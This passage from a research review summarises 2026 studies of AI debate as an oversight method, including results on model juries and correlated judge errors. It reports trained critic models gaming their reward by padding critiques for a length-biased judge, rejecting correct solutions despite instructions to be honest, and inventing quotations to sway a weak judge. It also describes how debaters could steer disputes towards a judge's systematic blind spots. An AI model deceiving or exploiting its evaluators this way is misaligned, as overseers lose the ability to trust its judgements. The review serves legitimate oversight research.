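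The critic could also exploit the judge. In trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

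Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a correct one. Early in training it often confirmed correct solutions, but by the end it rarely did.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections. This can happen because a correct solution may still have the best chance of winning, even when the judge wrongly rejects many correct solutions. The problems were easier than those in Kenton and colleagues' study, and the model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's private reasoning, which may make the experiment less like the training of a frontier model.

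Kenton and colleagues also trained debaters against a weakened version of their judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the model became almost as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff alone.

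A debater can also know the answer and fail to get it across. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for its own assessments learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked, or too hard to change, and in either case a better-informed critic wouldn't have been enough.

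### Mistakes that a whole jury shares

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper described by Carro and colleagues, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of claims. If the errors are random, repeating the debate and taking a majority vote will correct most of them. But if the judge always misreads double negatives, a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards a claim that contains one. Procedures that narrow a dispute to a single claim, such as prover-estimator debate, may give debaters many opportunities to do this.

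Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury of different judges could reduce the risk. Combining three people's votes worked well in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, on one test, the correlation between errors within juries of Qwen3 models was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the copies were always wrong together.

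Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed these juries' actual accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for shared errors missed by less than 1. Increasing one of the juries from one member to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is weaker evidence about voting because the jurors were wrong more than half the time.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten juries of three different models each was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When judges debated each other, they did worse than the strongest of them did alone.

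Carro and colleagues found that mixing models helped in larger panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The debaters had never trained against these panels. Debaters trained against a mixed jury would presumably learn to look for mistakes that most of its members share.
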